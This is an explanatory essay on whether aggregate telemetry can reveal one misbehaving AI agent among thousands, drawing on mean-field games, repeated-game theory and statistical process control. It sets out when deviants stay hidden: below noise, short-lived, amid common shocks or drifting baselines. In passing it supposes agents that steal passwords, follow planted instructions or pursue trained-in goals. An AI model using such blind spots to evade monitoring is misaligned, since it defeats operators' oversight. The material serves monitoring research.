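# Can aggregate monitoring reveal one misbehaving AI agent in a large population?

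## What does the mean-field result say about a single agent?

An AI agent is one running instance of an AI model that acts through tools. To repair a faulty program, for example, it might read files, run commands and search the web until it finishes or gives up. A company that deploys agents, called their operator, usually runs more than one at a time and may run thousands, many of them copies of the same model with different assignments. Together these agents form a population, and N is the number of agents in it.

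Operators can monitor a population of agents in two ways. With per-agent monitoring, the operator checks each agent's actions, logs or written reasoning separately. Aggregate telemetry gives the operator only sums or averages over the whole population, such as total network traffic per minute or the share of tasks that end in an error, with no record of which agent contributed what. Suppose one agent among a hundred thousand starts copying passwords out of the files it works on. It is a deviant agent, meaning one whose behaviour departs from what its operator intends and from what the other agents do. Whether aggregate telemetry can reveal it depends partly on statistics and partly on how agents affect one another.

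Mean-field theory describes how agents in large populations affect one another. It replaces the details of what every agent is doing with a single summary, the mean field, which is the average of the agents' behaviour or, more fully, its distribution (what share of the agents is doing each thing). One of its basic results is that a single agent's influence on the others vanishes as the number of agents, N, grows. This doesn't imply that one deviant agent in a large population must be undetectable, or that it can't do much damage, and the derivation of the result makes it fairly easy to see why.

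### Where mean-field games came from

The mean-field idea started in statistical physics. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) traces it to the study of large systems of identical particles that all act on one another in the same way. Tracking every pair soon becomes impractical, since a hundred particles form 4,950 pairs and a hundred thousand form almost five billion. But if each particle responds only to a few averages, a computer can calculate those averages once and then update each particle in turn. The work then grows in proportion to the number of particles, N, rather than to N².

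Game theory adds choice to this picture. Each player picks an action and receives a payoff, a number for how well things go by that player's own standard, which also depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Such equilibria become very hard to find when there are many players, and in the 2000s two groups independently worked out a way around this difficulty (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*). The French mathematicians Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, considered a very large number of rational players who see only a limited part of the game and choose their strategies using the global information that results from everybody's actions. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering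 and had wireless networks and road traffic in mind. They started from the observation that in many such systems each agent is barely affected by any other single agent but is strongly affected by the population as a whole.

*Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) illustrates large games with drivers who choose among several roads. Each driver cares about the others only through the congestion on each road, and one car hardly changes that congestion. The mean-field method assumes a level of congestion on each road and works out which road each driver would then take. If those choices produce the assumed congestion, the result is a mean-field equilibrium. The calculation never requires a driver to think about any other particular driver.

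Carmona and Laurière list three assumptions behind the method. First, the agents are exchangeable, which means that swapping any two leaves the statistics of the population unchanged. Second, they are weakly coupled, which means that each agent has so little effect on the others that aggregate effects dominate. Third, N is large enough that the actual distribution of behaviour is close to the one in the infinite-population limit. Copies of one AI model with similar assignments could plausibly satisfy the first assumption. Whether the second holds depends on how the operator has set things up, and an agent that gives orders to all the rest plainly violates it.

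### One switch among N agents

The central result takes only a few lines to derive. Let each agent do one of two things in a given hour. Action 1 is to run a long series of tests on servers that all the agents share, and action 0 is to skip the tests. With a₁ for the first agent's action, a₂ for the second's and so on, the average is

m = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N,

which here is simply the share of agents running the tests. Agent i's payoff uᵢ(aᵢ, m) depends on its own action and on m, and on nothing else. Suppose further that the payoff responds to m to a limited degree:

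|uᵢ(a, m) − uᵢ(a, m′)| ≤ L · |m − m′|.

The constant L is the most an agent's payoff could change if m went from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call this bound a Lipschitz condition. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) imposes it on both the agents' rewards and how their states change over time, and describes it as standard in the field.

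Suppose one agent switches from 0 to 1 and the others do not change. The sum in the numerator rises by 1, so m rises by 1/N. Every other agent's payoff therefore changes by at most L/N, which completes the proof.

The bound does not require the agents to be exchangeable. They may have different payoffs, and the one that switches may differ from the rest in any way, provided that the others respond only to m and its action is still a number between 0 and 1. The bound therefore covers a misbehaving agent, even though such an agent is by definition unlike the rest. The exact rate, 1/N, also matters. Azrieli and Shmaya study the largest change in any player's payoff when a single opponent changes strategy, and L/N is an instance of this quantity. If it shrinks faster than 1/N, a player's payoff is practically independent of what all the opponents do, even taken together. If it shrinks at exactly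 1/N, the effect of one opponent is negligible but the combined effect of all of them is not. Mean-field models have exactly this rate, which accounts for much of what the bound leaves open.

The calculation so far covers a single moment. Over time, the deviant agent could disturb the others slightly, and their adjustments could then disturb one another and the deviant. Huang and colleagues modelled this with agents whose states evolve continuously under their own control, random shocks and an average of influences from all the agents. When one agent changes its control rule, no other agent's state moves by more than an amount of order 1/N over a fixed stretch of time, whichever rule the deviant picks from the permitted range. Feedback increases the constant in this bound, but the bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

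### The noise is larger than the shift

Suppose that the payoff is waiting time, and that L is ten minutes: with everyone running the tests, each agent waits ten minutes longer for its work than with nobody running them. Suppose too that waiting time rises in a straight line with m, so that the bound is exact. In a population of 100, one agent that starts the tests makes each other agent wait six seconds longer. In a population of 100,000 the figure is six milliseconds. (The ten minutes stay the same only if the operator adds servers as it adds agents. If it does not, L grows with N and the comparison breaks down.)

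The average also varies for reasons unrelated to deviance. Agents have different tasks, and in some hours more of them need the tests. If each agent's activity has standard deviation σ and the agents vary independently, the variance of their sum is Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides the variance by N², so the average m has variance σ²/N and standard deviation σ/√N. Carmona and Laurière give the same order, 1/√N, for the typical error of a population average around its limiting value. For an agent that runs the tests half the time, σ is 0.5.

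| | N = 100 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in m when one agent switches | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Standard deviation of m | 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| Standard deviation divided by the change | 5 | 158 |
| Extra wait for each other agent | 6 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| Extra wait summed over all other agents | 9.9 minutes | 10 minutes |

The change in m from a single switch and the random variation in m both shrink as the population grows, but the change shrinks much faster. A thousandfold increase in N divides the change by 1,000 and the random variation by only about 32. A single switch shifts m by a fifth of its ordinary variation at N = 100, and by less than a hundredth at N = 100,000. The worry about invisible deviants is therefore sound for one switch of the smallest possible size, when the statistic is the average of an activity in which normal agents vary a good deal. Finding how much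 an agent would have to do before the effect was visible in the average takes a separate calculation.

Independence between agents also matters, because a model update or a busy day affects all of them at once. Averaging over more agents does not remove this shared variation.

### Approximate Nash equilibrium

The quantities 1/N and 1/√N also appear in the best-known theorem about mean-field games. Strategies worked out for an infinite population are approximately an equilibrium in a finite one, in a sense that Roy Radner made precise for markets with a few large firms. A set of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) reviews a long line of work showing that mean-field strategies have this property, with an ε that shrinks to zero as the population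 grows.

In the server example, let m\* be the average that the agents expect in equilibrium, and let each agent play a best reply to m\*. The actual average, m, differs from m\* by a random amount d.

1. If an agent sticks to its action, its payoff differs by at most L·d from the payoff it planned on.
2. If it switches, its payoff differs from the planned value of the alternative by at most L·d + L/N. The extra L/N is there because the agent's own switch moves the average.
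3. At m\* itself the alternative was no better than the original action.

An agent can therefore gain at most 2L·d + L/N. If the agents are independent, the expected value of d is at most the standard deviation of m, which is at most 1/(2√N) for actions between 0 and 1, so the expected gain is at most L/√N + L/N. If L is ten minutes, this bound is 66 seconds in a population of 100 and about 1.9 seconds in a population of 100,000.

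Of the 66 seconds, 60 come from chance and six from the agent's power to move the average. In the larger population, almost everything comes from chance. Huang and colleagues obtained the same 1/√N rate for their much more general model, plus a term for the gap between the actual mix of agent types and the mix in the limit. The rate reflects how far a finite population strays from its own average, not the strength of a single agent.

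Djete and Touzi point out that nearly all guarantees of this kind hold only on average, and so may allow rare but large departures from the predicted payoffs. They strengthen the result by showing that, under a fairly demanding continuity condition, the possible gain is small for every agent at once, whatever its starting position. Under a weaker condition, it is small for a part of the population that grows with N.

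Even in the stronger form, ε limits only how much a deviating agent can gain in the payoff the model assigns to it, so an operator can't conclude that no agent will deviate. An agent that learned a different goal in training, or that follows instructions an attacker planted in a web page, may gain a lot by the goal it is actually pursuing, even if its payoff in the model falls. ε also doesn't measure how much a deviation harms anyone else. The theorem does rule out one motive, since an agent with the assumed payoff would gain almost nothing by trying to steer the population.

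### Propagation of chaos

These theorems rest on *propagation of chaos*, where "chaos" means independence. Agents that start out independent remain very nearly so, even though each keeps responding to all the others through the mean field. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) states that the statistical dependence among any fixed collection of particles vanishes as N grows. Ten agents picked at random from a hundred thousand therefore behave almost independently, each facing the same background. With a common shock, the independence holds only after conditioning on the shock.

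The reason is the same L/N as before. Agent 7's behaviour carries information about agent 12's only if one of them has affected the other or a third agent has affected both, and each of these links has a strength of order 1/N. This justifies using the σ/√N formula for populations whose agents interact weakly. But a deviant agent also leaves hardly any trace in its neighbours' behaviour, so an investigator who questions the neighbours will learn little about it.

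The definition concerns a fixed number of agents, such as ten or a thousand, as N goes to infinity, so the result does not by itself cover all N agents at once. In particular, the classical theorem does not apply to the largest value in a population, because that value depends on every member. *Propagation of chaos for maxima of particle systems with mean-field drift interaction* (2022) gives the new proof needed to show that, under suitable assumptions, the largest value also behaves as it would among independent particles. A deviant agent may well be the extreme member of its population, so theorems about typical agents are a poor guide to it.

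### Influence, harm and visibility

One agent's effect on any other agent is at most L/N. Its total effect on the other N − 1 agents can therefore be as large as (N − 1) × L/N, which is almost L. In a table with a row for each agent affected and a column for each agent acting, no entry exceeds L/N. The sum of a row is the combined effect of all the other agents on one agent, and the sum of a column is one agent's total effect on all the others. Either sum can be close to L. So if the population has a large effect on its members, some member can have a large total effect on the population, even though its effect on each other agent is small.

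In the server example, each time an agent runs the tests for no good reason, the other agents lose about ten minutes in total, whether there are 100 agents or 100,000. If it does this every hour for a day, they lose about four hours.

Mean-field models can include externalities, the costs that an agent's actions impose on others. Huang, Caines and Malhamé, founders of the field, ask in *Social Certainty Equivalence in Mean Field LQG Control* how agents should act to minimise the total cost for the whole population. In a simplified version of their model, agent j has a state xⱼ and a cost (xⱼ − γx̄)² for its distance from a target, where x̄ is the population average and γ the strength of the coupling. If one agent lowers its state by one unit, x̄ falls by 1/N, the others' target moves by γ/N, and agent j's cost changes by roughly 2γ(xⱼ − γx̄)/N. Summed over the population, this is 2γ(1 − γ)x̄,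 which has no factor of 1/N. The cooperative solution therefore has each agent minimise its own cost plus a term for its impact on everyone else, and that term remains in the limit of an infinite population. An agent that omits the term can come close to minimising its own cost and still act against the group's interest.

An effect of this size is real but hard to see against the total. Huang, Sheu and Sun (2025) face this difficulty mathematically in *Mean field social optimization*. The population's total cost is of order N, but they need to calculate one agent's contribution with an error that shrinks to zero as N grows. They use methods from physics for computing tiny quantities alongside very large ones. An operator who reads only totals has a similar problem but lacks these methods. If 100,000 agents wait five minutes each, they wait a total of 500,000 minutes, or nearly a year, and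 the deviant agent adds ten minutes to that.

All of this harm passes through the average, but some of the worst harm an agent can do does not. The model includes only the payoffs of agents in the population, so it omits the loss to someone outside it whose password an agent steals. That loss depends on what the agent did, not on m or N. If the password opens a hospital's records, the damage is the same whether the agent had 99 colleagues or 99,999. Larger populations are even worse in one respect, because if each agent has the same small chance of going wrong, the expected number of deviant agents grows in proportion to N, while the mean-field bound on what each of them does to any one colleague keeps falling.

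The claims that a deviant agent has negligible influence, is harmless, and is invisible to the operator need separate evidence. Negligible influence concerns only the other agents, none of which gains or loses more than L/N under weak coupling when one agent switches. This bound does not support the claim that the switch is harmless to everyone inside and outside the population. Whether the deviant is visible to the operator depends on how its contribution compares with the ordinary variation in whatever the operator measures, and that comparison does not involve L.

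An agent that has no effect on the other agents can still change an aggregate or do serious harm. For example, an agent caught in a loop may send the same pointless request several million times to a server with capacity to spare. This affects no other agent and harms no one, but the traffic total jumps. The agent that steals a password also leaves the other agents unaffected and may do serious damage, but it adds only one to the millions of file reads counted that hour.

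Mean-field models replace a list of agents with the distribution of their states. Jeloka and colleagues observe that this removes the agents' labels, so nobody can look up the state of a particular agent. This makes it harder to identify a misbehaving agent, but detecting that there is one can be much easier. The random variation of order 1/√N comes from differences among well-behaved agents in the measured activity, and for some activities they don't differ. If no legitimate task ever involves connecting to a certain address, the population's hourly total of such connections stays at zero, and a single agent can raise it to one without influencing any other agent.

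## Does having no influence make an agent undetectable?

A total that normally stays at zero can reveal a single misbehaving agent to the operator. If the other agents can read the same total, they can also react to it, and then the misbehaving agent has a large influence.

### The paradox of the negligible agent

Economists found this problem in repeated games, where the same players meet every round and can respond to what happened earlier. In *When Are Agents Negligible?*, Levine and Pesendorfer (1995) describe the paradox that a model with a finite number of players, even a very large number, can have radically different equilibria from a model with a continuum of players. A continuum has infinitely many players, each with zero weight in the average.

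This example adapts one from Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026). Suppose N agents share some servers, and after each round of work every agent either deletes its temporary files or skips this chore. An agent's payoff for the round is the share of agents that clean up, minus 0.5 if it cleans up itself. If everyone cleans up, each agent gets 0.5, and if nobody does, each gets 0. Skipping saves an agent 0.5 and lowers the share by only 1/N, so in a single round an agent does better by skipping, whatever the others do.

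Now suppose the game repeats, and every agent sees an exact count of how many skipped in the last round. Each agent cleans up until a count is above zero, and never cleans up after that. An agent that skips gains slightly less than 0.5 immediately and loses 0.5 in every later round. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one. The later losses are worth 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0.5, and so outweighs the gain, when δ is at least one half. For agents this patient, everyone cleaning up is an equilibrium, whether there are 100 agents or 100,000. This still holds if agents see only whether anyone skipped, which is one bit per round, instead of the full count.

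If one agent skips cleaning in the continuum version, the share of cleaners stays at exactly 1, so nobody can react. The agent faces no penalty for skipping, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to clean up. Adding agents to the finite model never brings it closer to this outcome.

This example is consistent with the L/N bound. One agent's skipping directly harms each of the others by only 1/N. The rest of the harm comes from the others' rule, which makes their behaviour jump when the count goes from zero to one. In mean-field models, agents normally respond gradually to the average. The agent has influence in this example because the others can detect what it did.

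Levine and Pesendorfer list durable-goods monopoly, corporate takeovers and government policy as areas where the paradox had come up. If a monopolist sells long-lasting machines to finitely many customers and knows its exact sales, it can refuse to cut the price until it has sold one more unit, so each customer who holds out delays the price cut. With a continuum of customers, one customer's purchase doesn't change total sales, so the seller can't make its price depend on it.

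### What noise changes

Levine and Pesendorfer show that the paradox disappears if players observe one another's actions with noise and the noise in the aggregate doesn't shrink too quickly as the population grows.

In the server example, suppose each agent that tries to clean up still fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the count includes these accidents. The old rule quickly becomes unreliable as the number of agents grows. With 100 agents, only 37% of rounds have no failures, and with 100,000 practically none do.

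The agents could adopt a more lenient rule. With 100,000 agents, there are about 1,000 accidental failures per round, with a standard deviation of about 31. Suppose they permanently stop cleaning up once the count exceeds 1,063, two standard deviations above the mean. Accidental failures alone exceed that threshold in about 2.3% of rounds, so cooperation lasts 44 rounds on average and is worth about 22 to each agent (44 × 0.5). An agent that skips on purpose ends cooperation only if exactly 1,063 of the others fail, which has a probability of about 0.17%. Its expected loss is about 0.04 (0.17% of 22) and its gain is 0.5, so any agent that makes this calculation will skip.

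Whether noise fades "too rapidly" depends on how it compares with one agent's effect on the average. Noise from independent accidents shrinks as 1/√N and the agent's effect as 1/N, so in a large population the noise hides the effect. If instead the agents never fail and the counter misreads the total by at most 0.1, whatever the size of the population, the error in the average is at most 0.1/N. This is smaller than the agent's effect, so a single deviation always shows. In the working-paper version, Pesendorfer and Levine (1992) add that the noise must eventually disappear, presumably because the continuum model they compare with has no noise in its aggregate.

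Iijima and Oyama, in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, find the same contrast in a model where agents arrive at random times and each makes one irreversible choice. If arriving agents see exactly what everyone is doing and the cost of contributing is low enough, any large population has an equilibrium in which they contribute to a public good as long as everyone else does. If they see only a noisy signal that changes smoothly with the state of the population, nobody contributes once the population is large enough. Every agent's choice is then close to the best choice for an agent that wrongly believes it has no effect on the others.

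One kind of noisy signal in their model is a random sample of fixed size. If each newcomer looks at 20 agents out of 100,000, a particular deviant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in the sample. Iijima and Oyama also note that for any fixed N, sufficiently small noise restores the equilibria of exact observation. Whether an agent is negligible therefore depends on how precisely others can observe it, not only on the size of the population.

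### A watcher with few possible responses

Watching each agent separately may not let an operator escape this result. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) study one large player who observes the actions of many small players individually but with noise. They find that if the number of actions open to the large player stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria still converge to those of the continuum model.

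Suppose that an operator has a slightly unreliable log for each of 100,000 agents but can only let all the agents continue, slow them all down, or shut them all down. The operator's choice depends on all the logs together, so a single log will hardly ever change it. An agent that cares only about the operator's response therefore has almost no reason to care what its own log contains.

The agent in this example has negligible influence but is easy to detect. Its log may be excellent evidence, but the operator has no response that depends on it. An operator that can stop any selection of agents has 2^N possible responses, and because this number grows with N, the theorem doesn't apply. Per-agent monitoring is therefore a much stronger deterrent if the operator can also act against individual agents.

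### How many agents can be pivotal?

An agent is pivotal to the extent that its action changes the probability of a collective outcome, such as a shutdown. With the exact count, all 100,000 agents were fully pivotal at once because any one of them could end cooperation, but noise makes this impossible. In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996) find that the collective rule that gives players the most influence on average is simple majority rule with identically distributed signals.

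Suppose each agent's signal is equally likely to go either way. In a majority vote among 101 agents, each has about an 8% chance of deciding the result, and among 100,001 agents the chance is 0.25%. No other rule gives agents a higher average chance of deciding the result. So under any rule, at most about 6,400 agents can each shift the probability of the outcome by one percentage point or more, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's general bound also doesn't depend on population size.

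The bound limits how many agents can be pivotal, but a particular agent can still be fully pivotal. For example, if an operator looks only at agent 17 to decide whether to shut everything down, agent 17 is fully pivotal and no other agent affects the decision.

### An unknown number of bad agents

Uncertainty about how many players misbehave can hide a deviation in a total, as noisy observation can. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. Some players are "bad types" that always take the same action, such as skipping the chore, and nobody knows exactly how many there are.

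If there are n bad types and one rational player imitates them, the totals are the same as with n + 1 bad types and no imitator, so even an observer with a perfect count can't tell these cases apart. How well the observer can detect the imitator depends on how much the probability distribution of the number of bad types changes when it shifts by one. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this change by the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and shifted distributions give to the same event. If an observer sounds an alarm at certain counts, a deviation can raise the chance of an alarm by at most this difference.

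If a large population contains one bad type on average, arising independently, the measure is about 1/e, or 37%. For example, an alarm triggered by two or more skippers goes off 26% of the time without a deviation and 63% of the time with one. For a larger expected number n̄, the measure is roughly 1/√(2πn̄), which gives 13% for ten bad types and 4% for a hundred. Sugaya and Wolitzky also give a deliberately artificial exception, in which everyone knows that the number of bad types is even, so an odd count proves that someone has deviated. The observer needs a firm expectation of what the count would be without a deviation, such as zero for an address that no legitimate task contacts.

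Deterrence also weakens. In games like the prisoner's dilemma with random anonymous partners, where the bad action always earns more than the good one, rational players almost always take the bad action once the measure is close to zero, however patient they are. Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) had earlier shown that if each player has little effect on a public signal, equilibria of the repeated game approach those of a single round as N grows. They held the players' patience fixed, so their results leave open whether much more patient players could still cooperate.

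The argument depends on anonymity. Players who recognise their partners can each refuse to cooperate with anyone who has cheated them before, and this works with any number of bad types if the players are patient enough relative to N. But knowing identities isn't always enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that if some players never contribute to a public good, voluntary provision fails in large populations even when contributors can receive individual payments.

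### Penalties tied to a noisy total

In the server example, the threat to stop cleaning up was far too weak, and changing the threshold hardly helps. A higher threshold makes accidental collapses rarer, so the agents have more cooperation to lose, but it also makes one agent less likely to tip the count. The threat outweighs the gain from skipping only if the threshold is around 2,000 failures, twice the expected number, where the count is about as likely to land exactly on the threshold as anywhere above it. An accidental collapse would then occur less than once in 10^170 rounds, and the agents would have to care about losses that far in the future.

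In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this in general for collective incentives, under which all players' future payoffs move in fixed proportion to one another. Such incentives have almost no effect unless 1/(1 − δ), roughly the number of rounds a player looks ahead, is exponentially large in N. This holds even if everyone can see exactly what each player did. If the operator can only penalize all agents together, individual records therefore do little to deter misbehavior.

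They also work out how much information monitoring must supply when penalties can target individuals. Their measure is channel capacity, C, the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the players' individual outcomes that the signal can provide in a round. In equilibrium, the average amount a player could gain in a single round by deviating is at most

constant × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ),

where the constant depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. If C/N is tiny compared with 1 − δ, players behave on average almost as if there were no future. The information therefore has to grow in proportion to the population.

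The information in a total grows much more slowly than the number of agents. A count among 100 agents has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits. A count among 100,000 agents carries at most 16.6 bits, which is less than 0.0002 bits per agent. A system that records something about each agent separately, like eBay's seller ratings, provides information in proportion to the number of agents.

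The operator doesn't have to record everyone all the time. Suppose it audits a random 1% of agents each round and penalises only those it finds have failed to clean up. An agent that skips on purpose faces a 1% chance of a penalty, against 0.01% for one that fails only by accident. A penalty of about 50, which is what an agent earns from 100 rounds of cooperation, therefore offsets the gain of 0.5 from skipping. A well-behaved agent expects to lose only 0.005 per round to mistaken penalties, and none of these figures depends on N. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random auditing is close to the best possible use of a given monitoring capacity, with requirements that exceed the theoretical minimum by at most a factor of order log N.

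The paper's real-world example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup and fine them. The threat of a price war would give a single producer very little reason to comply.

### Which results need rational agents?

Most of these theorems assume that players look ahead, maximise a discounted sum of payoffs, and correctly predict how others will respond. The paradox depends on these assumptions, because agents that considered only the current round would skip the chore even under exact observation, and the finite and continuum models would agree.

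The bound on information also requires each player's outcome to contain some independent randomness. If noise is shared within groups of K players, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound holds with K × C in place of C. If all the players share it, the bound no longer depends on N. This matters for copies of one AI model, which may well make the same mistakes in the same rounds. The bound is also an average over players. In a market with one seller and thousands of buyers, where only the seller is tempted to cheat, watching the seller is enough.

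The probabilities in the examples do not depend on anyone's motives. One extra failure has a 0.17% chance of tipping a noisy count whether the agent skipped the chore out of self-interest or because of a bug. Economists assume rationality when they predict behaviour from these probabilities, and for AI agents the prediction could fail in both directions. An agent trained to clean up may keep doing so without any threat of a penalty. An agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker may be indifferent even to penalties aimed at it individually, in which case the operator has to find it and stop it.

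## How large must a deviation be before an average shows it?

An operator that can't deter a misbehaving agent has to detect it, and averages are among the easiest things to monitor. For example, the operator could record the average number of tool calls per agent every hour and look for a rise. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or running a command. A misbehaving agent may make more of them than its task requires, for instance by searching unrelated folders.

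Suppose there are 100,000 agents, each agent's hourly calls have a standard deviation of σ = 10, and one deviant makes 50 more calls an hour than it otherwise would. Populations of this size exist. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports about 349,000 simultaneous live sessions, including those waiting for their user, in one Microsoft 365 chat service that also calls tools. Fifty extra calls an hour is a lot for one agent, since the coding agents in *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 635,886 GitHub sessions, averaged 45.6 tool calls in an entire session.

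### Signal and noise in a population average

As in the server example, a rise of δ in one agent's count shifts the average by only δ/N, against random variation of σ/√N if the agents vary independently. Dividing the shift by the variation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

(δ/N) / (σ/√N) = δ / (σ√N).

In the example, the deviant raises the average by 0.0005 calls, the average ordinarily varies by about 0.032, and the ratio is 0.016.

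Quality engineers often set alarms at three standard deviations above and below the normal level. For normally distributed data, a stable process crosses one of these limits by chance in 0.27% of readings, or once in 370, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (SPC is statistical process control, monitoring a process with such limits). With hourly readings, that is a false alarm about every 15 days. A deviation with a ratio of 3 moves the average onto a limit, so about half the readings during the deviation set off the alarm. The single deviant in the example only changes how often the average crosses the upper limit from once in 741 hours to once in 703.

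If k agents each make δ extra calls, the shift and the ratio are k times as large. The ratio reaches 3 when

k = 3σ√N / δ,

which is about 190 deviants in the example, or 0.19% of the population. A single agent could produce the same shift by making about 9,500 extra calls an hour, between two and three every second. An agent stuck in a fast loop might do that, but one that is reading files and thinking about them probably would not.

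The number of deviants needed grows with √N. This boundary is a property of sums, not just a product of the three-standard-deviation convention. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) covers the case of many measurements, a small fraction of which have shifted by up to a few standard deviations. If fewer than roughly √N have shifted, they are too few to notice in any sum over the whole collection. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows the same boundary in regression. A test that pools all the possible effects is close to the best available if at least about √N of them are present, but not if there are fewer.

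A standard deviation of 10 probably makes detection look easier than it is. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed two weeks of traffic on a platform for general-purpose agents. The median session made two requests to a model, but 1% of sessions made 250 or more, and the busiest 5% accounted for 56.1% of all requests. The average was about 12 requests per session, and these figures together imply a standard deviation of at least 29. These are requests per session, not tool calls per hour, but if σ were 29 in the example, the average would reveal the deviants only once there were 550 of them, instead of 190. In a population of 100,000 such sessions, about 1,000 would make at least 250 requests for ordinary reasons, so a session that made 50 extra requests would not stand out.

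### Common shocks

The calculation so far assumes that agents vary independently. Suppose that each hour also brings a common shock, which adds the same amount to every agent's count and has standard deviation τ. Averaging does not remove this shared variation, so the standard deviation of the average becomes

√(σ²/N + τ²),

which never falls below τ, however large N is.

If τ is one call per hour, the noise in the example rises from 0.032 to just over 1. Reaching a ratio of 3 then takes about 6,000 deviants, or one agent making 300,000 extra calls an hour. The average of 100,000 agents is then about as noisy as the average of 100 independent ones, because σ²/τ² = 100.

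| Agents | Deviants needed, no common shock | Deviants needed, τ = 1 | Share of population, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 9 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 603 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 190 | 6,003 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 60,003 | 6% |

Without the shock, a given share of deviants becomes easier to detect as the population grows. The shock stops this improvement at a few hundred agents, and the smallest detectable share stays near 3τ/δ, or 6%.

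One call per hour is a small shock for agents that average around 46. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. An operator can allow for a regular cycle like this by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, so that τ includes only the remaining variation. Holidays, outages and new model versions are harder to allow for.

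*A postmortem of three recent issues*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a similar pattern. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of the requests for one of its Claude models to the wrong servers. Users complained, but the company found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change to its traffic balancing made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. By then complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Two other bugs had appeared in the meantime, which added to the confusion. In a population of 100,000, 0.8% would be 800 agents, which is well above the threshold without common shocks but well below the one with τ = 1, while 16% is above both. The comparison is loose because Anthropic was relying on complaints and on quality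 tests that it later described as too noisy, not on an average of tool calls.

### Averaging over longer periods

The operator could also average over T hours. A steady deviation still shifts the average by δ/N, but if the hours are independent, the noise falls to σ/√(NT), so the ratio of shift to noise grows with √T. Without common shocks, a single deviant making 50 extra calls an hour reaches a ratio of 3 after 36,000 hours, a little over four years. If an independent common shock with τ = 1 arrives every hour, reaching that ratio takes 36 million hours.

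For larger deviations, monitoring for longer is more useful. A cumulative-sum chart adds up each hour's excess over the normal level, minus a small allowance. It resets to zero whenever the total turns negative and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The statistics software company JMP compares the chart's average time to an alarm with that of a plain three-standard-deviation limit. The table applies JMP's figures to the example without common shocks.

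| Deviants | Signal-to-noise ratio in one hour | Hours to alarm, plain limit | Hours to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 63 | 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The cumulative sum chart detects 63 deviants in about ten hours on average. With only one deviant, either chart would raise alarms almost exactly as often as with none, so an alarm would give the operator almost no evidence that a deviant is present.

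A deviant also has to keep running for as long as the operator averages. If it runs for a day, its ratio peaks at 0.08 at the end of that day, and every further hour of averaging adds noise but no signal. In a 30-day average, the ratio falls to 0.014. Most agents finish far sooner than that. In the trace from Zheng and colleagues, the median task took 21.1 seconds if a user started it and 7.6 seconds if an automated process did, and 99% of tasks in both groups took less than 25 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked without interruption for a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile peaked at about 45 minutes.

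Sessions can stay open for much longer than this, but their agents are often idle. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 35,037 sessions of a deployed coding agent and finds that the median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. A deviant agent that makes 50 extra calls per hour of work, but works a fifth of the time, adds an average of ten per hour. The time needed to detect a deviation grows with the square of the reduction in its size, so this fivefold reduction multiplies the time by 25, from 36,000 hours to 900,000, or about a century.

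Averaging over a long period works better for measuring a persistent rate of misbehavior. If one agent in 100,000 is misbehaving at any given time, the excess keeps accumulating even though each agent is short-lived and a different one is responsible each time. The operator might eventually learn that something was wrong with its agents in general, long after most of the agents responsible had finished.

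To detect a deviant agent from the average, the operator must know what the average would have been without any deviants. If the normal level rose by 0.001 calls each day, it would rise by 1.5 calls over 36,000 hours (1,500 days), which is 3,000 times the 0.0005-call shift from one deviant. Updating the baseline as it drifts doesn't solve this, because a deviation that lasts long enough becomes part of the baseline.

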